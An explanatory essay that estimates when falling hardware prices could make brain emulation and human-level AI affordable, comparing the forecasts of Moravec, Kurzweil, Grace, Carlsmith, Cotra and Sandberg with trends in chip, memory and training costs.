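The roadmap forecast that memory would be the easier problem. It found that memory per dollar was growing tenfold every 4.8 years and predicted that by 2019, $1 million would buy 8,000 terabytes, enough for a spiking network, at about 13 cents per gigabyte. At the 2026 price of $1.67 per gigabit, the same amount of high-bandwidth memory costs $107 million, excluding the rest of the computer. Ordinary memory is cheaper, but its price has never come near 13 cents per gigabyte.

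Most of the 8,000 terabytes stores which neurons connect to which and the state of each connection, at eight bytes per synapse. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) gives about 1,000 terabytes for synaptic strengths alone, at one byte for each of 10¹⁵ synapses. Using 10¹⁴ synapses, as in Feng and colleagues' model, would cut memory and arithmetic tenfold.

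A B200 has 180 gigabytes of memory, so holding 8,000 terabytes takes about 44,000 of them, which would cost $1.8 billion. That is 100 times as many chips as are needed for the arithmetic at full speed. A machine large enough to hold the model could therefore deliver 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 1% of its peak, so low utilisation matters less than it seems to.

Slow growth in memory per dollar therefore makes the dates much later. If GPU memory per dollar keeps growing by 5.8% a year, the long-run rate for NVIDIA's fastest chips, the $1.8 billion cost would fall to $1 million in the 2150s. At 30% a year, the rate from the H100 to the B200, it would do so in about 2054. Neither rate is a reliable guide over thirty years, let alone a century, but at either one memory would become affordable well after arithmetic.

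Designers could avoid part of the problem by using fewer arithmetic units and more ordinary memory. Each LineShine node, for example, has 64 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory. El Capitan also has a much better balance of memory and speed than a cluster of B200s. It has 5,400 terabytes of memory, two-thirds of what the roadmap requires for a spiking network, and 1.7 times the required speed. But its price is still hundreds of times too high for a $1 million project.

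For an emulation at the level of electrophysiology, arithmetic costs more than memory today. Enough B200s to hold the roadmap's 10,000 terabytes would cost $2.2 billion, while enough to perform 10²² FLOP/s would cost $178 billion. If arithmetic per dollar keeps growing by 31–43% a year and memory per dollar by 5.8%, memory will become the larger cost in the early to mid-2040s. After that, further gains in arithmetic per dollar would do little to make the machine cheaper.

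An emulation run at one-hundredth of real speed needs one-hundredth of the FLOP/s but just as much memory, because it still has to store every synapse.

A brain simulation can use less memory if its connections are made up rather than measured. Feng and colleagues assigned synapses at random within limits set by brain scans, so their program can regenerate a neuron's synapses each time that neuron fires instead of storing them. Combined with a more compact index, this reduced memory use to 21.8% of the baseline in a test on a small part of the model. The method can't reproduce a particular person's connections, because no random-number formula generates them. An emulation would have to store its measured synapses, although ordinary data compression might help.

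Moving the data is harder than storing it. A B200 can read its whole memory 44 times a second (8 terabytes per second ÷ 180 gigabytes). The roadmap's spiking network needs 1,000 updates a second, so a machine that reads every synapse at every step would run about 23 times slower than real time.

An event-driven program avoids most of this reading by processing a synapse only when a signal arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this reduces the computing needed by a couple of orders of magnitude. The approach works less well for detailed neuron models, whose voltages change continuously, and for densely connected networks in which neurons fire often.

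Signals also have to travel between chips. In Feng and colleagues' simulation, the average message was only 357 bytes, while network links need packets of several kilobytes to approach full speed. If sent separately, such messages would use about 4% of the bandwidth. The program therefore bundles messages going the same way and uses the natural delay before a signal reaches its target to send some of them early.

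### Estimates for worms, flies, mice and humans

Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing and memory needed to emulate the brains of four species with two kinds of model. The simpler one treats each neuron as a point that adds up its inputs, leaks charge and fires at a threshold. The more complex one divides each neuron into five compartments with realistic ion channels and includes synapses that briefly weaken or strengthen with use. For models that update every neuron and synapse at each time step, the researchers assumed FP16 arithmetic and 32-bit storage.

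Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, gives GPU counts for the simplest case.

| Species | Neurons | Arithmetic | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | one modern GPU | one modern GPU |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | one modern GPU | one modern GPU |
| Mouse | 70 million | small cluster; about 20 GPUs in the simplest case | small cluster for the complex model |
| Human | 86 billion | large cluster; about 20,000 GPUs in the simplest case | for the complex model, a cluster close to xAI's Colossus |

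The AI company xAI built Colossus with an initial 100,000 H100s. Together they have 8,000 terabytes of memory, which matches the roadmap's figure for a spiking network. At 2025 prices, 20,000 H100s would cost about $520 million and 100,000 about $2.6 billion, excluding servers and networking equipment.

Even the complex model leaves out hormones and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), and its synapses can't change permanently, so the emulated person couldn't form new memories. A more faithful neuron might need hundreds of compartments instead of five, which would raise the cost proportionally.

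Experiments confirm that raw FLOP/s understate the difficulty. In 2024, a group at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,012 GPUs. Schons reports in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours, 120 times slower than real time, because the connections between GPUs were slow. The model also had only about 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth as many as a real brain.

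Memory is a problem even in simulating a fly's brain. *FPGAFly* (2026) notes that whole-brain fly models in a common software package still run 4.4 to 14 times slower than real time. It describes a simulation of a complete fly nervous system, with 166,700 neurons, on one FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. Delaying the step that turns each signal into thousands of synapse updates cut traffic to external memory by more than half without changing the results.

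### Sandberg's probability model

Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) combines hardware, scanning and neuroscience in a simulation of 100,000 possible futures, drawing separate values for four conditions in each.

| Condition | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Enough computing power | required detail centred on electrophysiology, give or take about one level |
| A project that can pay for it | $1 million to $1 billion for computing, with every factor of ten equally likely |
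| A scanner for a whole human brain | serious work starts within 30 years and succeeds about ten years later, with a standard deviation of ten years |
| Enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model | same starting date, but a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

In the model, a brain emulation arrives once all requirements are met. For computing power, the model repeatedly resamples Koh and Magee's historical price data and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to each sample. In 20% of runs, the curve levels off too low to provide the required detail within the budget, so the emulation never arrives.

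Among the runs that succeed, the median arrival date is 2064, and half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% are before 2040. Hardware is the last requirement to be met in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. If neuroscience or scanning comes last, cheap hardware accumulates in the meantime, and a project could afford many emulations at once.

The figure of 2064 is the median date among only the 80% of runs that succeed. Counting all runs, the chance of an emulation by 2064 is 40%, and it reaches 50% only in the early 2070s. These probabilities also assume that a working emulation is possible in principle. Sandberg describes the inputs as largely his own guesses, so the model is more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for predicting a date.

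### Hanson's objection to a permanent cost floor

An earlier version of the model used Nordhaus's price data. Its median date was 2059, but hardware never became good enough in 51% of runs. On his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objected that the curve forces the cost of computing to stop falling permanently, and that most runs approach this floor by about 2040. He could accept physical limits and slower progress, but he found it very implausible that artificial computing would always remain more expensive than biological brains, since brains seem far from optimal. He also objected to the fixed range of budgets, which implies that economic growth will stop.

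The point about budgets is correct, but budget growth has only a modest effect this century. A budget that grows by 3% a year takes 78 years to grow tenfold, while a typical computing trend delivers a tenfold improvement in less than ten. Growing budgets would change the result only in runs where the hardware narrowly misses becoming affordable this century.

The comparison with biological brains is strongest for coarse models. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so matter can do what a brain does with very little power. But a digital simulation of every protein in a brain may always use more power than the brain itself, because the computer needs thousands of operations to calculate an event that happens by itself in a cell.

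Switching to Koh and Magee's data reduced the share of failed runs from 51% to 20%, but the new curves rise too high. The median curve for 2100 gives 7.7 × 10²⁶ instructions per second per dollar. If each instruction erased a single bit at room temperature, one dollar's worth of hardware would produce over two megawatts of heat by Landauer's principle. The 90% range also covers 37 orders of magnitude, so we can learn almost nothing from the historical data about where the ceiling is. Sandberg acknowledges that many energy scenarios approach or pass the Landauer limit after 2050, and that the model ignores the cost of energy.

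### Why removing the ceiling delays the median to 2115

Sandberg also tried a pure exponential curve. Although this curve has no ceiling, it gave a later median date of 2115, with half of the dates between 2101 and 2129.

The main reason is the difference in slope. A pure exponential has one growth rate for the whole record, so decades of slower progress pull that rate down. An S-shaped curve's growth rate can change, so the curve can follow the faster growth after 2000 and continue at that pace until it nears the ceiling. For example, closing a shortfall of ten factors of ten takes 40 years if each factor takes four years, but 60 years if each takes six. The S-shaped curve forecasts less progress in the distant future but more in the next few decades, which matter most for the median.

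A straight line fitted to the whole record can also start too low, because it doesn't have to pass through the latest prices. Farmer and Lafond's method, which starts from the latest price, would avoid this. Finally, the two medians cover different runs. Without a ceiling, every run succeeds eventually, so that median includes the difficult runs that the 2064 figure leaves out. This difference accounts for less than ten of the 51 years between the medians.

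A forecaster could get earlier dates by fitting an exponential only to recent data, but Sandberg warned that choosing where the fit starts can produce nearly any growth rate.

### Data as the main barrier

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a lack of data limits brain models more fundamentally than hardware does. The best evidence is the roundworm, which no one has convincingly simulated even though scientists published the wiring diagram of its roughly 300 neurons in 1986. Schons notes that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons.

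A wiring diagram doesn't record how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs or how chemical signals change that response. Researchers have to infer these properties from recordings of living brains, and a detailed model of one neuron can easily have 50,000 adjustable numbers. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons, 1–2% of a mouse's and almost none of a human's. Schons expects recording every neuron in a mouse to take decades, and he thinks doing the same for a human may take centuries or prove impossible.

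One possible way around this is to predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure. For instance, researchers have found that the size of a synapse in the mouse cortex predicts its strength. An AI model trained on tissue that scientists had both recorded and scanned might learn many such relationships, though nobody has demonstrated this for a whole brain.

Scanning is improving faster than recording. In 2023, proofreading a mouse's wiring diagram by hand was estimated to cost $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks a complete mouse diagram could be made in about five years for $100 million, thanks partly to AI that traces neurons through the images. Diagrams of small animals' brains currently cost around $100 per neuron, and at that rate a human diagram would cost $8.6 trillion. Even at ten cents per neuron, it would cost $8.6 billion, about 16 times the price of 20,000 H100s.

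This comparison favours hardware because it uses the simplest neurons. If a faithful emulation needs electrophysiology, 10²² FLOP/s would cost $178 billion at today's prices, and hardware could again be the last requirement to be met. Moving from a spiking network to electrophysiology raises the computing requirement ten-thousandfold, which takes 26 to 34 years of progress at 31–43% a year. The estimates by Zanichelli and colleagues also exclude the computing needed to fit a model to its data, which they could not estimate reliably. Experiments on worms, fish and flies could narrow the range of hardware dates more than a better price forecast would, because they can test how much detail an emulation needs.

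## Dating human-level AI from the price of hardware

An AI doesn't have to copy a brain to do a brain's work, so forecasters who date human-level AI from hardware usually start from a lower computing requirement than forecasters of brain emulation. The rest of the calculation is the same:

**years to wait = log(FLOP/s needed ÷ FLOP/s the budget buys today) ÷ log(1 + yearly growth in FLOP/s per dollar)**

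### Moravec's retina and Kurzweil's $1,000 brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. By his estimate, the retina detects edges and motion at a million points in an image, ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he estimated that matching the whole brain takes 10⁸ MIPS.

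Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with chess chips equivalent to about 3 million MIPS. That is a thirtieth of his estimate, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, so the comparison adds little support for the estimate.

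Moravec expected AI to spread only when a human-equivalent machine cost about $1,000, because owners of supercomputers had more valuable uses for them. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he described how his estimates had changed:

| Time of estimate | Operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Apollo-scale project costing a few billion dollars | about ten years later |
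| Late 1970s | 10¹² | supercomputer | about 20 years later |
| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 computer | about 2030 |

The last tenfold rise in the requirement came from scaling up the retina by volume instead of by number of neurons. Prices had been falling faster than he expected, which offset the increase.

Ray Kurzweil used the same threshold of $1,000. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* lowered the estimate to 10¹⁶. He allowed several more years for the software and expected human-level AI by 2029.

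### What a brain's worth of computing costs

A $1,000 threshold is hard to justify. Grace (2015) pointed out that a $1,000 machine working 40 hours a week for three years costs about 16 cents an hour. A worker can earn hundreds of times that. She thought someone would build a human-level AI once the hardware cost about $1 million, which makes Moravec's date more than a decade earlier.

Grace converted Moravec's estimate for the brain, 10⁸ MIPS, to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Hardware then cost about 10⁻¹³ dollars per hour for each FLOP/s, so that much computing cost about $3 an hour. The table applies her price to other estimates and adds the cost in 2025, based on a $26,000 H100 running at its FP16 peak for three years. Both columns leave out electricity and the rest of the server.

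| Estimate | FLOP/s | Per hour, 2015 | Per hour, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | $0.03 |
| Carlsmith's central figure | 10¹⁵ | $100 | $1 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | $10 |
| Spiking-network emulation | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | $1,000 |

Based on Moravec's figure, hardware became cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009. Grace wrote that if Moravec was right and hardware was all that mattered, "we would already be in the robot revolution".

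The cost also depends on which resource is scarce. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* (2015) estimated that hardware matching the brain's arithmetic cost between $2 an hour and $700 billion an hour. The range was so wide because published estimates of the brain's FLOP/s differed by more than eleven orders of magnitude. For hardware that matched how fast the brain passes signals around its network, the estimate was $4,700 to $170,000 an hour.

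AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) converted the communication estimate to 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. It assumed that a worker costs $100 an hour, so three years of nonstop work would justify spending $2.6 million on hardware. Combining this with uncertain prices and growth rates, it gave a 30% chance that affordable human-level hardware already existed, a 45% chance that it would arrive by 2040, and a 25% chance that it would come later.

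Today $2.6 million buys 65 B200s, whose combined FP16 peak of about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is inside the range. At FP32, the chips' ordinary cores would provide only about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is below the range.

### Carlsmith's four methods

In 2020 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith investigated how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything a brain can do, given the right software. He did the work for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and consulted more than 30 experts. The minimum might be far lower, since a better design than the brain's could need less computing.

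| Method | Evidence | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | signals passing between neurons | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Functional, retina | Moravec's estimate, scaled up in several ways | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
| Functional, retina | neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Functional, visual cortex | image-recognition networks | 10¹³–3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | the brain's power use and Landauer's principle | up to about 7 × 10²¹ |
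| Communication | comparisons with the links in computers | from 10¹⁴ or less to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith relied most on the mechanistic method. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and he estimated that each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals reach synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He thought the computation needed to determine when each neuron fires, and to model the changes involved in learning, would probably fall within the same range.

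The two retina estimates show how much the functional method depends on which of a tissue's functions are counted. Moravec counted edge and motion detection, but the retina also anticipates motion and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that imitate the retina more closely use 10,000 to 100,000 times as much arithmetic as Moravec estimated, though they may use more than necessary.

The limit method divides the brain's 20 watts by the least energy that a standard FLOP could use. The result isn't a strict upper bound, because the brain may not do anything resembling a FLOP.

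Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. One H100 provides about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at FP16. He stressed that his estimates cover the computing needed to run a finished system, and that creating one could be far harder.

### Cotra's model of training

Training an AI model takes much more computing than running it. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* estimates that training the language model GPT-3 on the kind of computer that runs it would have taken tens to hundreds of years. Moravec foresaw something similar in 1998, when he imagined factories using supercomputers to train software and then copying it into cheaper robots.

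Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, therefore asked when a project could afford to *train* a transformative model, meaning one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her 2020 report started from a brain of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and assumed that a model would need about ten times as much to do the same work. For most of her estimates, the training requirement is:

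**training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × seconds per data point × number of data points**

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. The middle term, the "effective horizon length", is how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. It might be a second for predicting the next word and years for running a company. The number of data points rises with the number of parameters.

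Cotra weighted six estimates, or "anchors". The medians below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*.

| Anchor | Meaning | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computing from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | brain-sized network, 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | brain-sized network, 10³ to 10⁶ seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
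| Long horizon | brain-sized network, 10⁶ to 10⁹ seconds | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None | every anchor is too low | – | 10% |

The weights come from Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. Epoch AI's summary gives 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one.

To find when such a run becomes affordable, Cotra made these assumptions:

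- **Price:** A dollar buys 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025. The price halves every 2.5 years and levels off near 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar.
- **Spending:** The largest run costs $1 billion in 2025. This doubles about every two years until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, which grows by 3% a year.
- **Algorithms:** Better methods halve the FLOP needed every 2 to 3.5 years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

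The model gave an 8% chance that the training run would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Cotra rounded her own median to 2050.

Cotra's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar is too high for conventional chips. At the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimated, a dollar of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour pays for about 10²² FP16 operations. Cotra thought new kinds of hardware, such as optical computing, might eventually push prices lower. The ceiling hardly affects her median, though, because if the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, a dollar won't buy even 10²² FLOP until the early 2060s.

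### One run with different price trends

We can approximate the median with a single requirement. The lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors have a combined weight of 35%, and half of the medium-horizon anchor's weight brings the total to 50%. The median requirement is therefore about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

In 2025, $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The requirement is 75 million times larger, a gap of 26.2 doublings. Rising spending adds 0.5 doublings a year, cheaper hardware adds 0.4, and better algorithms add 0.33 if they halve the requirement every three years. Together they add 21.4 doublings by 2042, when spending reaches 1% of US GDP, about $400 billion. Spending then grows only as fast as the economy, so the last 4.8 doublings take another six years.

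| Change to the run | Year affordable | Shift in years |
|---|---|---|
| None (price halves every 2.5 years) | 2048 | – |
| Price halves every 1.7 years | 2043 | 4.6 earlier |
| Price halves every 4 years | 2054 | 5.6 later |
| Starting FLOP per dollar 9.4 times higher | 2044 | 4.2 earlier |
| Spending stays at $1 billion | 2060 | 12.2 later |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every 8 months | 2035 | 12.6 earlier |

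The base date is about four years before Cotra's median, because this version uses a single requirement and ignores the gradual levelling-off of prices. The last row also ignores her limit on algorithmic progress. Varying the price trend across its whole range, from 1.7 to 4 years, moves the date by only about ten years, less than changing either of the other two inputs.

Hobbhahn's reruns of the full model give similar results. He assumed slightly slower hardware progress than Cotra had, with a halving time of 2.8 years, and his best-guess median was still 2036. He had also shortened the halving time for algorithms to 1.3–1.6 years, lowered the estimate of the computing needed to run the AI model, and given more weight to the anchors that require less computing.

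In *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers from the 2022 tournament into the model, and the chance of affordable training by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. She identified slow growth in spending as the largest cause. A commenter replied that the training requirement matters more than any of these inputs, and that changing the distribution for that requirement alone gives a median date of about 2030.

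The amount of computing required is also the hardest input to check. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra's distribution for it covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. If computing per dollar grew 31% a year, cheaper hardware alone would take about 170 years to cross that range.

### Cotra's later revisions

In 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI to 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Among other changes, she corrected her starting price for computation, which she had based on the list rental price of NVIDIA's V100, about $1 an hour, running at a third of peak speed. The newer A100 gave two to three times as much computation per dollar, large customers got discounts of a similar size, and utilisation had risen to perhaps 50%. Together these meant that her 2020 estimate of computation per dollar was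 nearly ten times too low.

She made the change mainly because she revised what a transformative model must be able to do, not because of hardware. She had assumed it must do nearly all remote work, including science. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could quickly develop better ones. Automating AI research needs a smaller model and shorter training tasks. Her median has since moved to 2031 or 2032, for a somewhat less demanding milestone.

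### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Hardware part | Hardware result | AI part | AI result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1998) | 10⁸ MIPS for $1,000 in the 2020s | about right for arithmetic, far off for memory | humanlike robots soon after | strong at intellectual work, weaker in robots |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ per second for $1,000 around 2023 | about 180 times too optimistic at FP16 | human level by 2029 | still open, and plausible |
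| Grace (2015) | price falls tenfold every four years | too optimistic | raised chance of human-level AI as hardware passes the brain estimates | consistent, but hard to test |
| Cotra (2020) | 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025 | right for rented chips, about five times too low for bought ones | even odds by 2050 | probably too late |

Moravec's price forecast was good for its age. In 2022, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX graphics card provided about 61 teraFLOP/s at FP32 for $999, twice what he estimated a human brain needs, by Grace's conversion. An ordinary 16-core processor runs only a few hundred thousand MIPS, so the forecast holds only if GPU arithmetic counts. Counting it seems fair, since GPUs are good at work like detecting edges in an image. But Moravec also called for 100 terabytes of memory, and the card has 24 gigabytes. At 2026 prices, 100 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory would cost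 about $1.3 million.

The hardware Kurzweil forecast, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for $1,000, is much further away. At the B200's price, $1,000 buys 5.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at FP16, or 2.3 × 10¹⁴ at FP4. If FP16 speed per dollar grows by 31–43% a year, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ FLOP/s between about 2040 and 2044. His AI forecast looks much better than his hardware forecast, which suggests that AI never depended on brain-level computing costing only $1,000. Companies run large models on expensive servers and spread the cost over many users.

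At Grace's rate, the price would have fallen 316-fold between 2015 and 2025. The H100's price per FLOP/s was about 114 times lower than her 2015 figure when measured at FP16, but only eight times lower at FP32.

Cotra's price forecast was very accurate by its own measure. An H100 rented at $2.84 an hour in October 2025 gave about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar at 40% utilisation, compared with the 4 × 10¹⁷ she forecast. A buyer who kept the same chip busy for four years would have got 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, counting only the price of the chip. Her 2022 correction implies 3.8 × 10¹⁸ for 2025, about twice the buyer's figure.

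Cotra's largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares her assumption of about 30% progress a year with a measured rate of about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition in which the computing needed to match an older system, AlexNet, halved every 16 months. She lengthened this to 2–3.5 years because she expected slower progress on a broader task. Estimates for language models collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) give halving times of six to eight months. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

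Nobody can fully score her AI forecast before 2050. But AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is hard to reconcile with a median in the 2050s.

### Does cheap hardware bring the software?

The main objection to all these dates is that a computer as powerful as a brain does nothing useful without the right program. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, believed in the 1970s that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

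The record supports the objection against any simple version of the argument. Supercomputers reached Moravec's first estimate of 10¹² operations per second in the late 1990s and his second, 10¹³, by the early 2000s, but neither milestone brought anything close to human-level AI. The true requirement may be higher, but if forecasters can raise their estimate each time hardware passes it, the dates they predict can't be tested.

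Moravec answered that researchers find better programs once their computers are powerful enough to try them. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but AI programs still ran at around 1 MIPS, because research groups bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. He blamed this for much of the field's slow progress. After 1990, the power available to individual programs roughly doubled every year, and programs began to read printed text, recognise speech and steer cars over long distances.

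The timing fits his explanation, but research methods and data were improving in the same years, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much of the progress came from hardware. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes later, more direct evidence from a review by a University of Chicago group. The review found that the largest past advances in algorithms needed a lot of computing to develop and test, so researchers couldn't have found them in small experiments and then scaled them up. The group's own tests were small, so this finding rests mostly on its reading of the literature.

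Training weakens the objection further. As Carlsmith noted, it turns computing and data into software that nobody would know how to write by hand, so a laboratory can produce part of the missing program by using more FLOP. AI therefore still depends on hardware, but through the total computing available for training and experiments rather than the date at which one machine matches one brain. A laboratory can increase that total by spending more as well as by buying cheaper hardware.

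The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's model for a different reason. He expected a new method to make estimates based on brains and existing AI irrelevant, just as the first workable aeroplane made earlier calculations about flight irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten points out that no such method had appeared by early 2026, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than the model predicted. The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the model mostly restates an assumption that Moore's law will continue. The run above supports only part of this criticism. A slower price trend delays the date by several years, but faster algorithms can more than offset the delay.

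### Hardware prices in the models of 2025 and 2026

Recent models still include hardware prices, but give them a smaller role. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach to include the effect of AI speeding up its own development, and his model put full automation of the economy around 2040. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, John Crox's 2025 revision, moved that date to about 2030. Crox used measurements showing faster growth in computing and algorithms, and assumed that AI could already automate a few percent of AI research.

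The next table compares his growth rates with those in our run of Cotra's model before spending reaches its cap. Each source's share is its fraction of total growth, measured on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of growth | Cotra, per year | Crox, per year | Share, Cotra | Share, Crox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.41-fold | 2.5-fold | 41% | 37–40% |
| Hardware price | 1.32-fold | 1.35- to 1.6-fold | 32% | 13–19% |
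| Algorithms | 1.26-fold | 3-fold | 27% | 44–47% |

Hardware progress in Crox's figures is at least as fast as Cotra assumed, but its share is about half as large because everything else grew faster. Spending has continued to grow faster than hardware has improved. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year in late 2026 and OpenAI's threefold.

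Other models no longer compare machines with the brain, so they don't forecast a date when a machine will equal one. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) forecasts, among other milestones, the full automation of coding. It estimates how much training that needs using the "time horizon" measured by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI can complete. A 2026 update by the AI Futures Project made the forecasts slightly earlier. Hardware prices still affect such forecasts because they help determine how fast effective computing (the amount of computing multiplied by gains from better algorithms) can grow.

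Hardware may account for more of the progress than the 13–19% shown in the table. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats algorithmic progress as depending on computing, because researchers need chips for their experiments. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rate of the time horizon. If we accept this and divide all progress between spending and hardware prices, hardware's share rises to 25–34% at Crox's rates.

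Falling hardware prices would also account for a larger share of the growth in computing if spending slowed. Crox expected this growth to become hard to sustain around 2030, when a single company might have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for training. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing adds about a year to the time needed to build it, which would delay a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to 2035. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by then, its date will depend more on the price of chips than it does today.

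## How hardware prices enter the cost of training and running AI

The amount of computing in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the computing each dollar buys:

**training FLOP = spending × FLOP per dollar**

Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold. Because the amount of computing equals spending times FLOP per dollar, FLOP per dollar must have grown 1.43-fold a year (5 ÷ 3.5). On a logarithmic scale, larger budgets account for 78% of the growth in training computing and cheaper computing for 22%.

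At these rates, computing per run grows 15,600-fold over six years, because budgets grow 1,840-fold and each dollar buys 8.5 times as much computing. Cheaper computing accounts for a similar share of the growth if we use measured trends in chip price-performance instead. The share is 17% at the 31% annual growth between the H100 and the B200, and 25% at the 49% annual growth in Epoch AI's spending-weighted series.

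### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Training computing can also be split into physical factors:

**training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × training time**

Epoch AI estimated how fast each factor grew from 2018 onward, using models whose training runs were among the ten largest when the models came out.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
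|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50 to 1.91 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53-fold | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6, somewhat below the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly, because some models lack data on at least one factor. Epoch AI left out utilisation, which grew about 1.1-fold a year among the 22 models with an estimate, because the sample was small and the trend was slight.

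The number of chips used in a training run grew about 1.69-fold a year and the length of runs about 1.53-fold, so chip-hours grew about 2.6-fold a year. Training costs grew at a similar rate over roughly the same period, so the cost of a chip-hour must have stayed fairly constant, even though each chip-hour delivered about 41% more arithmetic every year.

### What a training run costs

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) studied 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023 and found that the cost of a final training run grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. A simpler method, which multiplied chip-hours by cloud rental prices, gave almost the same growth rate but costs about twice as high.

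In their main method, a run costs the electricity it uses plus the value its hardware loses while the run is under way:

**hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32**

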